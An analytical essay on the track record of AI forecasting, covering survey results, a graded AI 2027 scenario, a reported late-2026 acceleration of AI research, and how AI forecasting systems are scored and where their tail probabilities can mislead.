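| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
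| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

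The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, and far better than a forecast of no change. But the survey came after the trend had changed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3, which had already raised the best scores on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench from 55% to 72%. Forecasters still had to judge how much further the scores would rise, but they didn't have to foresee that reasoning models would work.

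Forecasters did worst on Cybench of all the benchmarks. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI suspects that some didn't extend the existing trend because the test looked hard. Others expected AI companies to hide high scores on hacking tasks. Both reasons were plausible, but extending the trend would have produced better forecasts.

Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three related questions are too little evidence to conclude much.

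Forecasters erred most on revenue. Many seem to have assumed that it would double or triple in a year, in line with the past trend. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, offers a simple explanation for why the total grew faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rose toward Anthropic's. At the end of 2024, OpenAI was earning at a yearly rate of about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion. If the first grows 3.5-fold and the second tenfold, the total a year later is about $28 billion, close to the actual figure. (Todd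 was writing in 2026, so forecasters at the start of 2025 would have had less reason to trust the tenfold rate.)

A series can speed up even when each of its parts keeps growing at the same rate. Forecasters who relied on the overall trend missed this. They would have come much closer by extending the two companies' trends separately, so the accuracy of an extrapolation depends partly on which trend the forecaster chooses.

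Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the near-term questions as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy was also similar among people with different long-run views.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's review from early 2026, concludes that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

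In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, later than the predicted date of June.

The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. It is an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The result for coding time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is graded. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario.

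The group deserves credit for making predictions it could grade and for reporting that most of the measurable ones had been too fast. But the predictions for 2025 cover the part of the scenario before AI research starts to speed itself up, and a forecaster who expected steady progress forever could have made nearly all of them. Grading them shows whether the group judged the starting pace correctly, but provides little evidence about the acceleration that made the scenario famous.

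### The acceleration of late 2026

Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It fitted a trend line to the scores of 13 successive record-holders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to mid-November, the line gave a score of 168, with a 90% interval from about 164.5 to 174.

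On November 11, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. That score is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule, and at the top of the interval. About one result in twenty should fall above a calibrated interval of this kind, so a single score there is only moderate evidence that the trend has changed. It also can't distinguish a jump from a second trend break.

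METR had more direct evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

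The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. This ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The lower figure may reflect Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or other companies tuning their models more closely to benchmarks.

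METR also tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. The acceleration in late 2025 probably had other causes as well.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion that Anthropic has sped up therefore has some public support, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

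### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project had been revising its own forecasts throughout this period. One of its members is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 review of the Good Judgment Project's methods. The revisions went in both directions:

- During 2025, the group came to expect the main milestones later than before.
- Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
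- In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier, and that it felt somewhat more confident in them.
- On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, the dates moved sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

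They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

A good forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, so revising in both directions is not a fault. The size of the November revision is more revealing, because it shows that people who had spent years thinking about this kind of acceleration still underestimated how soon it would come. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, even the version of their model that predicted the fastest progress had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

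One surprise at 4% doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated, just as one missed 3% forecast didn't prove that the superforecasters were in 2020. The surprise also depends on METR's estimate. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is nearer 1.3 times, which would not have surprised METR, the model may have been right in August and the November revision may be an overreaction.

The new forecast draws on several methods. Most of them extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated or its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. These methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of them rely on the same company's data from roughly the same year, so their agreement should add less confidence than agreement between independent methods would.

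### The case for trusting smooth trends

People have often made less accurate forecasts by replacing a trend with a story. In the 2022 tournament, individuals couldn't beat a simple extrapolation. In the 2025 survey, forecasters found reasons to depart from the trend on Cybench. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in most of its measurable predictions for 2025. Even after reasoning models changed the trend, progress continued steadily along a new trend line for nearly two years.

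On this view, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, forecasters should respond to November 2026 by adopting the new rate and waiting for evidence before assuming that it will rise again. Earlier claims about AI speeding up work also give some reason for caution. The AI Futures Project notes that in METR's randomized trial of early-2025 coding tools, experienced programmers took *longer* when they could use AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, but employees' estimates of their own productivity are still weaker evidence than measurements.

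The weakness of this view is that forecasters have to decide when the old trend no longer applies. In April 2024 the trend was 8 points a year, and extrapolating it would have led to the 12-point error described above. Smooth trends look so reliable partly because we judge each one after learning where it began and ended.

### The case that automated research changes the conditions

A trend continues only while its causes do. AI capabilities grew fairly steadily for years, as did the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power. If AI systems now do much of the research, better AI speeds up research, which leads to better AI. A forecaster's good record from before this feedback began would be weak evidence of how well they can predict what happens next.

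Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If growth in compute hasn't sped up, methods must be improving more than twice as fast for the total to double. Suppose methods used to contribute half of all progress. They must then improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
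2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now has the effect of making every researcher work ten times as fast.

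Anthropic's employees put the figure at about 12, which is surprisingly close. But each step depends on an assumption that nobody has measured well. For example, if experiments need much more computing power relative to labor than Cotra assumes, researchers would need a larger speed-up, and it would be harder to push progress much further by adding AI labor.

The main disagreement is about whether faster AI progress will cause further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The opposing argument is that the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

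A calculation shows why short-range forecasts can't settle this yet. Suppose AI now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. The next step of that size might take another six months, 20% less time because AI is speeding up research, or 10% more because ideas are getting harder to find. In each case, the same percentage change repeats at every later step.

| How long each step takes | Progress after 12 months | Progress after 24 months |
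|---|---|---|
| 20% less than the one before | 2.3 years' worth | 7.2 years' worth |
| The same | 2 years' worth | 4 years' worth |
| 10% more than the one before | 1.9 years' worth | 3.5 years' worth |

After one year, the first two cases differ by 0.3 years of progress at the old rate of 14 points a year, or about four points on the index. That is well within the width of Epoch AI's interval for a single new model. After two years, they differ by more than three years of progress. A forecaster who believed in the first case and one who believed in the second could answer a year of quarterly questions almost equally well, like the two advisers who agreed about everything except whether the exchange rate would break.

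The people making these forecasts have good short-run records. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, and Kokotajlo came 41st out of more than 400. Those results are a reason to take their reading of benchmarks seriously. But the survey did not cover a period when automated research was driving progress, and people who expected human-level AI later scored just as well.

Studying the feedback directly would provide better evidence. Researchers could measure how much longer projects take without AI, or whether a company's progress keeps accelerating while its supply of computing power for experiments stays flat. Forecasters could also state now what speed-up they expect METR to find if it returns to Anthropic in six months. The AI Futures Project's model had assigned a probability to the November figure in advance, so we know that METR's estimate was unlikely under that model.

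## What the track records of AI forecasting systems test

The people now predicting an acceleration in AI have good short-run records, and so do some AI systems that a lab or government could consult instead. Such a system typically combines one or more language models with software that searches the news and merges several forecasts into one. In three contests, the best of these systems now perform about as well as top human forecasters.

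The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, late in the summer season, a bot was first, humans were second and third, and bots were fourth and fifth. AI systems took the top two places in the final standings in September. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

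Metaculus also runs FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for what happened, so the professionals gave the actual outcomes about 0.3% more probability in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025 they led by 20 points, which is 22% more probability. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team might be the better one. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

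ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). On questions taken from prediction markets, Cassi's system was slightly ahead by August 11, with 76.6 points to the superforecasters' 75.6, according to a pseudonymous reanalysis in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). A perfect score is 100, and always answering 50% earns 50. The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and just 57 of their market questions had resolved, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard different questions were.

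### Short questions about current events

| Contest | Questions | Time ahead | Results reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup | About 50 a season | About four months at most | Total points |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | 297 (56% binary, 31% numeric, 13% multiple choice) | Under five months | Question type |
| ForecastBench | 500 a round, half from prediction markets and half from data series | Varies; main rankings begin after 50 days | Market or data |

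None of these breakdowns separates rare events or turning points from everything else.

The Cup includes questions about elections in Nepal and a possible US attack on Iran, and Metaculus adds new questions every week. According to Wilson's spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), typical FutureEval questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. On ForecastBench, the Cassi entry is dated May 10 and the institute announced parity on July 16, so the outcomes that counted toward that result came at most 67 days after Cassi's forecasts.

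ForecastBench includes many unlikely events. For half of its market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 1. But most of these were questions that traders considered nearly settled, not questions about remote catastrophes. If 125 such questions each had a 2% chance of a surprise, two or three surprises would occur per round on average. A system that answered 0.01% to all of them would have an expected Brier score on those questions only 0.0004 worse than one that answered 2%.

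ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9. A lab that asks about its own secret research can't give its adviser a market price to start from.

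The data questions cover series such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on these questions first, in May 2026. The institute points out that such questions suit language models because looking up data and establishing base rates helps answer them. A system could do well on them by extending trends.

Developers who generate questions automatically may leave out questions with extreme probabilities for the same reason IARPA did. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions that would resolve within about three months. They planned to discard as trivial any questions that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

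### How averaging, recalibration and capping change small probabilities

Most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a set minimum and maximum, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. These steps can greatly change a small probability with almost no effect on the average score.

Suppose a system caps its forecasts so that they never go below 1%. An event with a 1-in-10,000 chance then gets the same forecast as one with a 1-in-100 chance. For the rarer event, the expected Brier penalty is 0.0099², or about 0.0001. If one question in twenty is like this, the average score worsens by about 0.000005, whereas the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on Bosse and colleagues' questions was 0.015. But for someone who would lose $10 billion if the event happened, the cap raises the apparent expected loss from $1 million to $100 million.

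Developers have good reason to use caps. On FutureEval's score, if the bots forecast 0.01%, the professionals forecast 1% and the event happens, the bots lose 461 points on that question. Over 99 questions, that miss lowers their average by 4.7 points, far more than the summer gap. If the event doesn't happen, the bots gain only one point on that question.

Mistakes in recording outcomes also create an incentive to use caps. An expert checked 100 of the outcomes that Bosse and colleagues had recorded automatically and found one "yes" that should have been a "no". If about 1% of non-events are recorded as "yes", a system that correctly estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance will get its best expected score by answering about 1%.

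**Recalibration.** One way to recalibrate is to raise the odds to a power that would have improved past forecasts. A power above 1 pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1, and a power below 1 pulls them toward 50%:

| Original forecast | Power of 1.5 | Power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 58% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.06% |

Hundreds of resolved questions might support a formula that raises a 60% forecast to 65%. The same formula lowers a forecast of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, with almost no data to support that change. Bot makers who answered Metaculus' spring survey disagreed about whether such adjustments help even on ordinary questions.

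Suppose a forecasting system combines five runs of a model. Four runs estimate a 0.01% chance of an event, and the fifth, which found an alarming report, estimates 5%. The median is 0.01% and the mean is about 1%. Using the median discards the only warning if the report is accurate, but using the mean exaggerates the risk about a hundredfold if the report is false.

Ordinary scores give little help in choosing between the median and the mean of several forecasts. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) had each model answer every question five times. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.1352 using the median and 0.1362 using the mean. Averaging more forecasts isn't always better. In FutureEval's summer round, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

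An evaluator can ask for the individual forecasts as they were before any of these steps, which would show whether a stated 1% is an estimate or just the lowest number the system can give. Those forecasts could still be unreliable, and testing their tail calibration would take a much larger number of extreme outcomes than these contests include.

### Asking a model about past breaks

A direct way to test a model's judgment about turning points is to have it forecast the period after a known turning point, using a model whose training data end before then. The test is valid only if the model has had no other access to the outcome.

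Lu checked whether later information had leaked into the news summaries given to the models. For 334 questions from 2024, Lu retrieved the news afterward and filtered it by publication date. For another 130 questions, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, so it couldn't include later information. The models' scores on the two sets did not differ significantly.

That is reassuring about ordinary questions, which resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. Hindsight is harder to keep out of questions about famous turning points. Even a genuine article from December 2019, such as a short report about pneumonia in Wuhan, can reveal the answer if a search engine ranks it first because of what happened later.

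The model's own training can also leak the answer. For example, o3 may not be a fair test of whether a model could have predicted that AI progress would jump when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Lu lists o3's training cutoff as May 31, 2024, but o3 is itself a reasoning model, and later stages of its training may well have taught it about the jump. Older models avoid this problem, but they are much weaker than the systems people would consult today.

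Even with no leaks, a test made up of famous breaks runs into the forecaster's dilemma and rewards alarmism. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 40% chance of a break and another always says 5%, which is the true rate. Their Brier scores would be:

| Test | Always 40% | Always 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 famous breaks | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| The same 10 breaks and 190 ordinary periods | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The evaluator should therefore choose dates without regard to what followed. Bosse and colleagues' method could help. They saved the results of web searches made in October 2025, and a model released later made its forecasts from the same material. An evaluator who saved search results every month would have evidence from before the next turning point that contains no later information, as well as evidence from many months without a turning point.

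### Conditional forecasts, ranges and revisions

Another approach is to ask conditional questions about what would happen if a break occurred. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmark for conditional questions. Scoring these forecasts takes many questions, because if each condition has a 5% chance of being met, only about one forecast in twenty will count.

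A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. Suppose a lab asks how likely an acceleration is if it doubles its security budget. The answer might be high only because labs spend more on security when they expect an acceleration. To study this problem, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can change one thing in a saved game, replay it many times, and count how often each outcome follows. That would give them known frequencies even for rare outcomes, though the real world may not have fixed rules as a game does.

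Full probability distributions would reveal more than yes/no answers. In FutureEval's spring round, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numeric questions and lost by 2.5 on binary ones, but there were only 27 numeric questions. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the bots' worst forecasts don't count against them.

As of July, the institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. Checking extreme quantiles will take a lot of data. Even if outcomes exceed a system's "1%" level 3% of the time, there is a 20% chance of seeing at most one such outcome in 100 independent questions.

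A break in a trend also tests how quickly and how far a system revises its forecasts. FutureEval gave bots only 90 minutes per question in spring, and ForecastBench takes one forecast per market question, so neither contest measures this well. An evaluator could ask every month for a forecast of a series' value a year ahead. Suppose a series that has been rising by 8 points a year starts rising by 15. Three months after the break, a system that predicts a rise of 10 has made 29% of the necessary revision, and one that predicts 14 has made 86%. The baseline would again be a refitted trend line.

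Such a test should include false alarms, because a system that overreacts to everything will also revise quickly after a real break. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared AI with markets and superforecasters on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and the AI did about as well as the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that superforecasters rightly kept their forecasts steady when there was news but no signal from the Fed, whereas an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The criticism also applies only to systems that depend on market prices.

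### An AI adviser on a sudden acceleration

Suppose an AI adviser has an excellent record on 200 quarterly questions about benchmark scores. A lab asks it for the chance that the lab's research will double in speed within six months, and it answers 1%. A $20 million plan would prevent a $10 billion loss if the speedup happened, so the plan's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance is above 0.2%.

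The lab should first find out whether the adviser can give an answer below 1%. If the adviser can't, and the individual forecasts were all near 0.01%, its real estimate is too low to justify the plan. If the forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 5%, the lab should read the reasoning behind the highest one before accepting any average.

The lab should also look at the adviser's instructions. Metaculus' standard prompt for its own bots told them to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for a quarterly question, but *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) warns that such a habit may mislead forecasters on longer ones. The lab can delete the line, ask again and see how much the forecast changes.

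It can also ask about a longer period, such as two years. A constant 1% chance every six months comes to about 4% over that time. If the adviser says 30% instead, it should be able to explain why the risk would rise so steeply. If it can't, the 1% may come from a habit of expecting little change in the short run.

The adviser's forecast may be too low. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. But some experts told Alexander that they saw no general problem with forecasts of AI, and one miss at 5% proves little, so it is hard to say how much the lab should raise the 1%.

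The lab has an advantage over outside evaluators because its internal records aren't on the internet. It can give the adviser those records up to some past date, ask it to forecast the next six months, and repeat this for every quarter on file. If the adviser's model never trained on those records, it can't have seen the answers. The records may contain only one or two real changes of pace, but the test would still show how often the adviser predicts changes that don't happen.

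If these checks leave the lab unsure whether the chance is 0.3% or 3%, the $20 million plan is still worth buying. A $100 million plan that would prevent the same loss is worth buying only if the chance is above 1%. The lab could ask the adviser now which internal measurements would raise the adviser's forecast above 1%, and check them every month.
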